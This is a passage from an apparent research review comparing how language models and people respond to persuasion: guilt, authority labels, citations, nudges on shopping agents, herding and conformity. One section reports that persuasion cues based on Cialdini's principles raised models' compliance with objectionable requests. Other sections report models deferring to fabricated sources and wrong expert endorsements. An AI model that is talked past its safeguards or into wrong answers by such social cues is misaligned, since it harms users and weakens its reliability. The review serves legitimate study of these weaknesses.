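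Donation rates did differ for some individual strategies. Persuaders who tried to make the other person feel guilty got a donation in 32.7% of dialogues, against 56.0% for those who didn't. A typical line was "Don't you want to help stop that?" after a remark about children dying of hunger. When persuaders offered something in return, such as matching the donation, they got a donation in 72.2% of dialogues, against 52.2% when they didn't. Donations were also more common in dialogues with appeals to commitment and consistency (63.5% against 51.2%).

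Persuaders may use guilt partly as a last resort, when they sense that they are failing. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of people donated, compared with 15.6% when it first appeared late. People were still less likely to donate after early guilt than when no guilt was used, but there were only 37 early cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Reciprocity may also be partly a result of how the conversation is going, since persuaders may offer to match a donation once the other person has begun to agree.

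Most schemes classify guilt as an emotional appeal, which could hide differences between models and people. The scoring instructions for the GPT-5 conversations list guilt with empathy, pride and hope, and Chen and colleagues' broad definition would also cover it. But empathy was associated with more persuasion on the forum, while guilt was associated with much less in the donation dialogues. An average of the two could be near zero even if each had a strong effect. A model could then match people on emotional appeals overall while responding differently from them to both guilt and empathy.

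What persuaders say could still matter considerably despite the low pseudo R². A typical dialogue contained four or five strategies, and the most common category appeared in 72% of dialogues. Recording only whether a category was present therefore discards most of the differences between conversations, including the order of the strategies and how well the persuader used them. The labels are also noisy. The main model labeled guilt in 104 dialogues and the other two in 35 and 36, but only 16 dialogues received the label from all three. Yet with each model's labels, the donation rate was about 23 points lower in the dialogues with guilt.

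## Experiments that change only the source or the framing

An experiment that keeps the claim the same and changes only its source or framing can test whether credentials put people off. Labelled conversations can't, because persuaders may turn to credentials when they are already losing. In these experiments, most models respond strongly to an expert or official source. Few of the experiments include people, and in one that does, people and models favoured opposite sources.

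### The human baseline for sources

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Hovland and Weiss (1951) showed that people discount information from an untrustworthy source when they receive it, and that the discount fades over time. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 2004 review by Pornpitakpan that links credibility to the message, the medium and the audience as well as the source. In the Missouri experiment, for example, the expert mattered mainly to students whom the exam would not affect. Schuster and colleagues also cite evidence from Yan (2023) and from Nowak and Krämer (2025) that people give more credit to speakers with academic titles. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), 180 people rated the credibility of online posts. Adding a professional title to the sender's name changed the ratings,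 but there was no detectable difference between the two titles tested. Because the size of a source's effect on people varies, a fair comparison with a model needs the same messages and the same task.

### Supervisors, peers and experts

Huang and colleagues tested six models on 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful language. They argued for the wrong answer over four turns, with no note about the speaker, the "one of us" note, or the supervisor note. The table shows robustness, the percentage of initially correct answers that the models kept through all four turns, averaged over the three sets of questions.

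| Model | No note | In-group note | Supervisor note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7 | 74.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3 | 44.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7 | 18.0 | 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 38.5 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The supervisor was clearly more persuasive than the peer for only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B, and the difference was between 5 and 6 points. Both notes roughly doubled Mistral 7B's resistance. Llama 3.2-3B gave way almost every time, whoever was speaking. (The paper also gives a second set of figures for Qwen 2.5-72B, about 7 points higher but in the same order.)

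These differences depend on whether the researchers also asked the model to state its confidence. Without that request, GPT-4o-mini's robustness on general-knowledge questions was 86% with the in-group note and 82.5% with the supervisor note. With the request, the figures fell to about 81% and 40%. For Llama 3.3-70B, the request instead eliminated a gap of about 10 points on the same questions.

The persona given to the model could matter more than the speaker's identity. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its average robustness by 19 points, far more than the supervisor note did. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to persuade, so this instruction imitates the human trait poorly.

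Experiments with experts give clearer results than those with supervisors, who have power over someone but may know no more about the question. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes/no questions and told them that a group of experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time. When nine experts were wrong about a reading-comprehension question, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine other models were wrong. Without being told others' answers, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of these questions, so nine other models had little influence. Friends had about as little. On moral questions, the models sided with nine experts against the dataset's answer 63.9% of the time, and with nine other models 38.7%.

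Bajaj and Tiganj also set a single person against another model. The tested models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did on the reading questions, 91% of the changes were towards the person if that person was an expert, and only 40% if the person was a friend.

Models are also swayed more by endorsements from higher-ranked people. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions, each followed by one line giving the answer a person favoured. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical exam questions right without any endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, by 3 for a third-year student, by 9 for a chief resident and by 36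 for a physician. The other models generally showed the same pattern, though less neatly.

The endorsements contained no argument, so these results show that a label alone can change a model's answer. They do not establish that models give experts too much weight, because a physician's opinion is good evidence about a medical question and nothing indicated to the models that the experimenters had given the physician a wrong answer. Many people who were unsure of the answer would also follow the physician, but neither team tested people.

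### Verified sources and citations

Models increasingly get information from search results and documents, where the source is a website or publication. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared this kind of source with a user. They gave eight models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. The note either attributed the answer to "the verified source" or came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and said they were "pretty sure".

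When a note attributed a different answer to a verified source, seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their initially correct answers. Most of the models did so less often when the note attributed the answer to the user. Gemini-3.1-Pro did not give more wrong answers with either note. A further test on five of the models varied only the wording of the source. Hedged suggestions changed the fewest answers and "verified" sources the most, so seeing another answer does not fully explain the effect.

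The comparison between source and user is harder to interpret because the two notes differ in certainty as well as in who is speaking. "Verified" implies that someone has checked the answer, while "pretty sure" admits some doubt.

Kumar and Chopra also studied the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads text. They estimated how an endorsement from a source and one from a user each shift these numbers, then removed one shift at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source shift reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user shift reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Two other models showed a similar split. This is good evidence that deferring to a quoted source and agreeing with a user are partly separate processes in these models. Training a model to stop flattering users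 may therefore leave its deference to documents largely intact.

On trivia questions, a model's answer depends on what it already knows as well as on the source. Schuster and colleagues removed the effect of prior knowledge by inventing the facts. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, building or organisation, and attributed each table to a different source. Models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, although repetition could reverse this order. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without, and tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

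Academic titles had only a weak effect in this experiment, which seems to conflict with how sharply influence rose with medical rank. Relevance may explain the difference, since a physician is likely to know the answer to a medical question, while a professor has no special reason to know the budget of a fictional event.

Citations have a less predictable effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims, and used another model to judge whether seven models' answers were accurate. Fabricated citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. On false claims, they reduced errors in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 14 points. If models simply deferred to citations, errors should have fallen on true claims and risen on false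 ones.

For those three models, a fabricated citation seems to have worked as a warning. That would be reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A model might well give less weight to a claim about a film if the citation is to a medical journal. The prestige of the journal and the author's surname made almost no difference.

### Models as judges

Developers also use models as judges, to score or compare other models' answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested whether labels saying who wrote each answer can sway such a judge. It presented pairs of labelled answers, then swapped the labels. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18% in favour of whichever answer had the expert label. Swapping "human" and "unknown" shifted them by 7%. The overall order of preference was expert, human, language model, unknown.

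Because the answers stayed the same, this is a fairly clean test of the label. Tests that write the authority into the answer are harder to interpret. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model adds invented studies and academic jargon to wrong answers and rewrites the correct ones to sound casual or hesitant. A judge that then picks the wrong answer might be responding to the citations, the jargon or the other answer's lack of confidence, so the test is demanding but can't measure the effect of the citations alone.

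### The same sources shown to people and models

Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) asked people in 24 countries to rate profound-sounding but meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) repeated the experiment with six models. Each model played 301 of the original participants, using their demographic details and attitudes, and rated the same statements with the same attributions.

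On a seven-point credibility scale, people gave the scientist 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Four of the models rated the spiritual leader higher, by between 0.3 and 0.8 points, and the other two rated the sources about equally. When the models answered as themselves, all six rated the spiritual leader higher.

When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, every model's ratings of the spiritual leader fell, and most models then preferred the scientist. The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the subject rather than simply favoring spirituality, whereas people gave the scientist credit even for New Age language. The result may not extend to other topics, because the experiment used only two statements of each kind and no people rated the physics versions.

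Guan also tested the effect of a source's track record. The models read a log in which one villager had forecast a river's level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. On a 100-point scale, they gave a new river forecast between 16 and 41 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it. Five of the models also preferred the better forecaster's views on hidden natural causes, such as whether a fever came from the goat pens, but the forecasting record added at most 6 points to explanations that involved spirits. This part of the study had no human participants.

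Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, found another difference between people and models. Turkish speakers reporting a past event choose between two verb endings, and the experiment varied only how trustworthy their source was. People used the ending *-DI* relatively more often for trusted sources and *-mIş* for doubtful ones. Ten models showed no stable pattern, and many of their shifts went in the opposite direction from people's. The task measures how speakers pass on information, not whether it persuades them, but the results suggest that models can miss a distinction that people make routinely.

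Models discount anonymous hearsay. Jhang asked models how likely a conclusion was before and after giving them new information, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the hearsay version moved the models' estimates 2 to 9 percentage points less in the expected direction. People also discount information from untrustworthy sources, but the study has no human estimates to compare the size of the effect with.

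### Emotional and other framing

There is much less evidence about emotion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites two studies in which messages written by language models persuaded people less when they used emotional framing than when they emphasised reasoning. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people are persuaded by emotion and models by reason, although a skilled human writer might use emotion better than a model.

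Their own experiment comes closer to changing only the tone. They showed 320 people predictions by GPT-4o, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The style did not meaningfully change how many decisions people got right. The extreme versions also used exaggerated and manipulative language, so they differed from the neutral ones in more than emotion. The researchers did not show the explanations to other models.

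Tone is difficult to isolate because an emotional version of an argument usually loses some of its content. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked whether identical twins can be different genders and counted "no" as correct. The logical message for "yes" describes a mutation that affects the sex chromosomes. The emotional message has the reader imagine holding a boy and a girl and describes the event as a miracle. If a model resists the emotional message more, that may be because the message gives no mechanism, rather than because models are insensitive to emotion.

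A smaller change of wording gives a cleaner comparison. Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022) asked people how confident they would be in a scientific or religious belief if a trusted expert who shared it said that how it worked was "unknown" or "a mystery". Guan put the same questions to six models playing those participants. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 with either wording. The models' confidence fell by 0.12 to 0.63 after "unknown", but hardly changed after "a mystery". For scientific beliefs, people's confidence fell slightly more after "a mystery" than after "unknown" (1.13 against 1.00). The models' answers implied that mystery is acceptable in religion but not in science, a distinction that people make only weakly, if at all.

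Models do not always react more strongly than people to a change of wording. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and two models rated research findings written in three forms: as general truths, in the past tense, and with hedges. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 found the general statements more credible than laypeople did. But switching from one form to another changed the models' credibility ratings by amounts that did not differ detectably from the changes in laypeople's ratings. A model's ratings can therefore be higher than people's and still help predict which wording people will find more credible.

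### Populist news and simulated readers

An early experiment in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether readers simulated by a language model respond to the framing of news as people do. It copied a study by Bos and colleagues, who had shown 7,286 people in 15 countries one of four versions of a news article. Every version warned that people's purchasing power was likely to fall. One was neutral, one blamed politicians, one blamed immigrants and one blamed both.

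Readers then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the article (persuasion) and how willing they were to act on it, for example by sharing it (mobilisation). Bos and colleagues also measured relative deprivation, the feeling of having received less than one deserves. They expected blame to make the article more effective, especially among readers who felt deprived.

Griffin and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate 2,153 readers, drawing their traits at random from the published statistics. The table gives the main effects in scale points. For relative deprivation, it gives the change in the effect of blame with each extra point of deprivation.

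| Effect | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on persuasion | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Blaming immigrants, on persuasion | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Blaming politicians, on mobilisation | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.46 |
| Blaming immigrants, on mobilisation | −0.24 | −1.09 |
| Deprivation and blaming politicians, on mobilisation | +0.06 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Deprivation and blaming immigrants, on mobilisation | +0.09 | −0.03 (not significant) |

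Blaming immigrants made the article less effective for both people and GPT-3, which is the most striking match. Bos and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so GPT-3 was not just repeating what the theory would suggest. Of the 12 framing effects that Griffin and colleagues examined, three were significant in both groups, all in the same direction, and four were absent in both. Two appeared only in people and three only in GPT-3.

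GPT-3 missed only the two effects involving relative deprivation. Among people, feeling deprived made blame more mobilising, or at least less demobilising. GPT-3 produced higher ratings overall for deprived readers, so it had used that information, but the effect of the framing did not vary with the reader's deprivation. This may be partly because the researchers drew each simulated reader's traits independently, while in real people deprivation probably goes together with age, education and politics.

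GPT-3 also exaggerated the three effects it got right, making them 4 to 8 times as large as in people. Its simulated readers varied only about half as much as real ones, so relative to that variation, the effects were roughly 10 to 15 times too large. A campaigner who relied on GPT-3 would have learned correctly that blaming immigrants backfires, but would have expected a dramatic loss of support when the real loss was barely noticeable.

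The GPT-3 version in this study, text-davinci-003, is obsolete, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The design is still worth copying because it compares the effect of each framing as well as the average ratings. The averages alone would have been misleading, because GPT-3's average persuasion rating was close to the human one (5.28 against 5.11) even though it responded to the framing much more strongly than people did.

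### The missing human comparisons

The forum data could not show whether credibility itself influences models or merely accompanies other qualities of a good reply. In the experiments with experts and verified sources, most of the models tested changed their answers when only the label changed, so credibility itself does influence them. These experiments do not show whether models overvalue credibility compared with people, because Bajaj and Tiganj, Mammen and colleagues, and Kumar and Chopra all tested only models. Giving people the same questions and endorsements would be fairly cheap, but people would have to find the questions about as hard as the models do, since anyone who is unsure has more reason to follow an expert.

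The evidence on emotion is incomplete even for models. The forum comparison relies on sixty replies that used emotion alone, and none of these experiments showed people and models a calm and an emotional version of the same argument. For now, the claim that models undervalue emotion has much weaker support than the claim that they respond to authority.

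## Social proof, commitment and default options

A "bestseller" badge, an earlier promise or a pre-ticked box can change what both people and language models choose, even though none of them offers an argument or an expert's opinion. In some experiments the effect on models is several times as large as the effect on people, and in others it is similar or smaller.

### Why these tactics work on people

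Psychologists explain social proof by two motives, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in 1955. People treat what others do as evidence (informational influence), so a diner who knows nothing about two restaurants may sensibly pick the fuller one. They also go along with a group to be accepted, even when they privately disagree (normative influence). The best-known illustration of normative influence is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Several actors all gave the same plainly wrong answer about which of three lines matched a standard line, and then a participant had to answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time.

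Commitment tactics rely on people's wish to be consistent with what they have already done. The homeowners Cialdini describes had already acted as supporters of road safety by putting a card in their window, so they found it harder to refuse a billboard on their lawns.

A default is the option that takes effect unless someone chooses another. Comparing the alternatives and switching to one takes effort, and people also tend to prefer whatever is already in place. Defaults and messages about other people's choices are both nudges, which steer a choice by changing how options appear without removing any of them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analytic reviews in which nudges typically had average effects of about 6 to 9%. Those averages cover many kinds of nudge, and a single default can have a much larger effect.

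### A choice between baskets

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compares people and models in a game where the player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The human data came from earlier experiments by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023).

Each type of prize is worth a known number of points, and these values always add up to 30. A basket holds between 0 and 10 prizes of each type, but the player has to pay to see how many, usually 2 points per number. The score is:

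score = sum of (points per prize × number of that prize in the chosen basket) − points spent on looking

Suppose prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. A basket with five As and four Bs is worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, and a player who looked up three numbers before choosing it would lose 6 points and score 137. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and playing as well as possible earns about 184. Eight models, all now old, played a text version of the same games.

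The researchers tested three common nudges:

- **Default.** Before looking at anything, the player could accept a recommended basket, or decline it and play on. This was always the basket with the most prizes, so it would pay the most if all prizes were equally valuable.
- **Suggestion.** A line such as "Consider basket 5" pointed to one basket and gave away its largest number for free, either at the start or after the player had chosen.
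- **Highlighting.** Looking up the numbers for one prize cost 1 point each, while the others cost 3.

| Nudge | Choice measured | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Took the default basket | 88% (51% without the nudge) | 100% for GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku; about 90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Early suggestion | Took the suggested basket | 37% | 62% to 99% |
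| Late suggestion | Switched to the suggested basket | 34% | Five models clearly higher; two lower, at 13% and 15% |
| Highlighting | Looked at the cheaper prize first | 81% (58% without the nudge) | Three models higher, at 88% to 98%; most others lower |

The term "hypersensitive" fits some of these results better than others. Without a nudge, most models picked the default basket about as often as people did, so a model that rose to 100% with the nudge moved by nearly 50 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not differ detectably from people. Accepting the default was also a good strategy. Models that always accepted it earned 179.5 points on average, slightly more than the 174.9 that people earned, although that difference may be due to chance. GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 points without the default, which is worse than choosing at random,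 so it did far better by accepting the default.

The early suggestion is better evidence of a weakness, because it pointed to a basket chosen at random. People's earnings hardly changed, at 171 points without the suggestion and 172 with it, while GPT-4o's fell from 171 to under 159. With highlighting, when the cheaper prize was not the most valuable one, people looked up fewer of its numbers than any of the models did. The overall percentages don't show this difference.

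Cherep, Maes and Singh then tried two ways of making the models choose more like people. Asking the models to reason step by step could change which baskets they chose, but made little difference to how much information most of them looked up. Showing them 12 games played by people had a larger effect. The researchers measured the gap between people's and models' searching with a statistic, D, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With the human examples, GPT-4o's D in the suggestion game was 0.12, too small to distinguish its searching from people's, while the other models' D stayed between 0.34 and 0.58.

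Neither method removed the sensitivity to nudges, even in the default game, where the human examples included as many players who declined the default as players who accepted it. A model can therefore search as people do and still respond differently from them when the game recommends something.

### Agents that operate screens

Newer models can act as agents that read and click on web pages as a person would. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 such agents in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as pasta and coffee, for a total of 21,600 choices.

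Some agents saw a shop with no nudges. Others found one product in each category already selected, or saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time if the nudge had no effect.

| Version of the shop | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
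| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues predicted that more reasoning would weaken the effect of a default and strengthen the effect of a satisfaction label. They class a default as an automatic nudge, which works when the chooser doesn't stop to think, and a satisfaction label as a reflective nudge, which works only if the chooser takes in the information and weighs it. On average, the results matched their prediction.

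These are averages, and the models differed widely. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, which is chance level, so the nudge no longer worked. The effect on the satisfaction label came mainly from smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which rose from 91% to 99%. Some of the larger models were already at or near 100% without reasoning, so they had little or no room to rise.

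These percentages also come from a task with little at stake. The shopper asked only for a "preferred product" in each category and gave no preferences, so keeping the product already selected had no obvious downside for an agent. The satisfaction label was real information about quality, and a person with no other information might well follow it too.

The experiment copied one that Ingendahl and colleagues (2021) had run with human shoppers, and Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people did. How much the shoppers enjoyed effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference, though less reflective people were slightly more likely to keep the default. This only loosely resembles the result for the agents, since switching on a model's reasoning is very different from comparing people with different personalities.

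### Popularity claims in online shops

Cherep, Ma and colleagues gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products, some with an added line such as "This product is a best seller!" Across all the lines they tested, the added text made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. For the models, the effect ranged from −4.0 to +37.2 points and was larger than the human effect in eight of the 17.

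The researchers describe the models as more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but only some models were more susceptible to added messages. The effects were largest when the two products had the same rating and price. In that version, the effect for GPT-5 rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points, and GPT-4o's reached 62.1. No people took part in that version, and they might also have relied more on a badge if nothing else separated the products.

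The averages also mix social proof with other tactics, since the ten lines included expert recommendations, limited editions and free shipping. An endorsement by the review site Wirecutter had the largest effect on the models, followed by a buy-one-get-one-free offer and then the bestseller line. The modest human effect seems to have come largely from the Wirecutter line, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people responded to the bestseller claim alone.

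A model may also ignore a badge for reasons unrelated to good judgement. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it had viewed first, and no message changed that. But the models could disregard expert recommendations when given a reason. In a separate test on six of them, telling the agent that its user distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of the added lines.

Counting choices also can't show the effect of a stronger badge once a model already picks the product with the badge every time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoided this problem by raising the price of the product with the claim in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the claim is worth to the model. The table gives this increase for headphones, as a percentage of the normal price.

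| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |

For GPT-4o, the 10,000-customer claim offset about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while a vague claim of popularity offset less than a dollar. The number of customers may not explain the whole difference, because the stronger claims also say "best-selling". A lower figure also doesn't always mean that popularity influences a model less. Claude Sonnet is so sensitive to price that even an attractive claim can't offset much of it. Buecheler and colleagues tested no people, so we can't tell from these figures whether models overpay for popularity.

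Small effects of popularity can also build on one another, because each choice changes what the next chooser sees. In the Music Lab experiment of Salganik and colleagues (2006), people chose songs to download, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) ran a similar test on 13 models and measured how far the group's choices drifted from those made independently. On average, models drifted about nine times as far as people when the social influence was weak, and four times as far when it was strong. GPT-5 came close to the human level, and models without reasoning drifted two to three times as far as those with it. The people and models were given different material and tasks, so the paper treats the human figure as a rough benchmark.

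### Agreement with a group

In experiments modelled on Asch's, however, models often conform less than people. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's participants. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since most of the models' questions tested knowledge or logic, while Asch's participants only had to compare the lengths of lines.

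The effect of group membership is more useful to compare because it is a change within each audience. Abrams and colleagues (1990) found that people conformed 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, and 8% when it belonged to another. Soffer and colleagues gave models similar labels, some as arbitrary as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The models also conformed more with their own group (16.7%) than with another (7.6%), but the gap was about 9 points instead of 50.

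Reasoning step by step cut the models' conformity to a majority without group labels from 13.3% to 6.7%, but in the grocery experiment it made models slightly more likely to follow other customers. The difference may be because reasoning can show a model that the majority is wrong about a logic puzzle, but can't show it which of two packets of pasta is better.

Whether models follow a group also depends on what the group says. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a gap in a sentence. They repeated each question 100 times to measure how often a model gave each word. They then offered the model a choice of words and told it up to ten other participants had all picked one it favoured less.

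When ten other participants backed a word that the model sometimes gave anyway, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never given but that left the sentence's meaning largely unchanged, and there was no increase for a word that changed the meaning. Results were similar with five participants. Asch's participants often agreed with answers they could see were wrong, whereas these models switched only between answers that were already close. This looks more like informational than normative influence, although a word that changes a sentence's meaning is not always wrong.

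Yet models can also behave as if they cared what a group thinks of them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the other participants wanted the other. Four of the six models conformed more often when their vote was public than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public vote, but conformed much more when the vote would also affect its later evaluation. Making the vote public didn't make either fruit a better choice, so informational influence alone can't explain these changes.

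### The "parahuman" interpretation

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that cues based on Cialdini's seven principles raised models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations. They call this tendency "parahuman" and write that models respond to social persuasion "the way humans do". That phrase could mean that a tactic moves models and people in the same direction, by the same amount, or for the same reason.

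All seven principles, including commitment and social proof, increased compliance, which supports the claim about direction. Other experiments found exceptions. In Buecheler and colleagues' test, when two products cost the same, Claude Sonnet chose the one with "only a few left in stock" just 19% of the time, although scarcity is supposed to make things more attractive.

Meincke and colleagues report no group of people who received the same cues, so their study can't show how the size of the effects compares with that in people. They also warn against ranking the principles by their results, because the effects varied considerably with the wording of each principle. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the order of the seven effects with the order found in people. In the experiments that include data from people, the models' responses range from weaker than people's to several times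 as strong.

The cause is harder still to establish, because many processes could produce compliance. Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is training. Models learn from huge amounts of text in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, and human raters then reward them for being agreeable. If so, models may have learned the pattern without the motives behind it. Bajaj and Tiganj point out that models don't experience social approval or embarrassment as people do. They suggest conformity must instead come from learned rules of thumb, from following instructions or from an implicit estimate of who is reliable.

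Commitment tactics may work on people and language models for different reasons, which a count of who complied would not distinguish. A person who has agreed to a small request may accept a larger one to avoid feeling inconsistent. A model's earlier agreement is part of the text from which it produces its next reply, and agreeing again may simply be the most likely continuation.

Researchers can narrow down why a model conforms by checking whether it gives other people's choices more weight than they deserve as evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses tasks in which probability theory determines the right weight. A model that gives others' choices that weight is using them as evidence, while one that gives them more may be showing something closer to normative influence.

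In Asch's experiments on people, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when a single actor gave the right answer. Models don't reliably show this effect. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, when the mistaken majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from that group barely changed conformity, which was 16.4% instead of 16.7%. An ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that Qwen2-72B also conformed more, at 39.9% instead of 30.0%, when one of six other participants disagreed with the rest. In these cases, one dissenter did not protect AI agents from a shared mistake, although it would be expected to if models conformed for the same reasons as people.

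## Argument quality, evidence and style

Arguments give reasons, unlike badges and default options. The Missouri students whom the exam would affect responded strongly to the quality of those reasons, and better arguments tend to persuade language models more often too. But an argument can be better because it contains more facts, gets more of them right, expresses more confidence or keeps closer to the question, and people and models do not seem to respond to these qualities in the same way.

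### Strategies in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in final opinion between people who had one and a control group that did not.

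The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can |
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values |
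| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Use any or none of the other strategies |

The information strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next-best strategy was only 1.37 points better than the basic instruction, and moral reframing and deep canvassing were worse than it.

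These results show how a chatbot follows an instruction, and a skilled person might follow it differently. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, so its stories may be less convincing than a neighbour's. In deep canvassing, part of a short conversation also goes to listening, which leaves less time for arguments.

### More claims, less accuracy

Using the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few strategies to compare. In a broader analysis of all the experimental conditions, including different models and kinds of training,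 the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Making more claims doesn't necessarily make an argument better. People may have weighed each fact and found the case stronger (the central route), or the number of facts may have impressed them (the peripheral route). The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the information strategy changed what the models wrote about as well as how many claims they made. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, which suggests that at least some of them had thought about the arguments. But that figure covers all the strategies together, not the information strategy alone.

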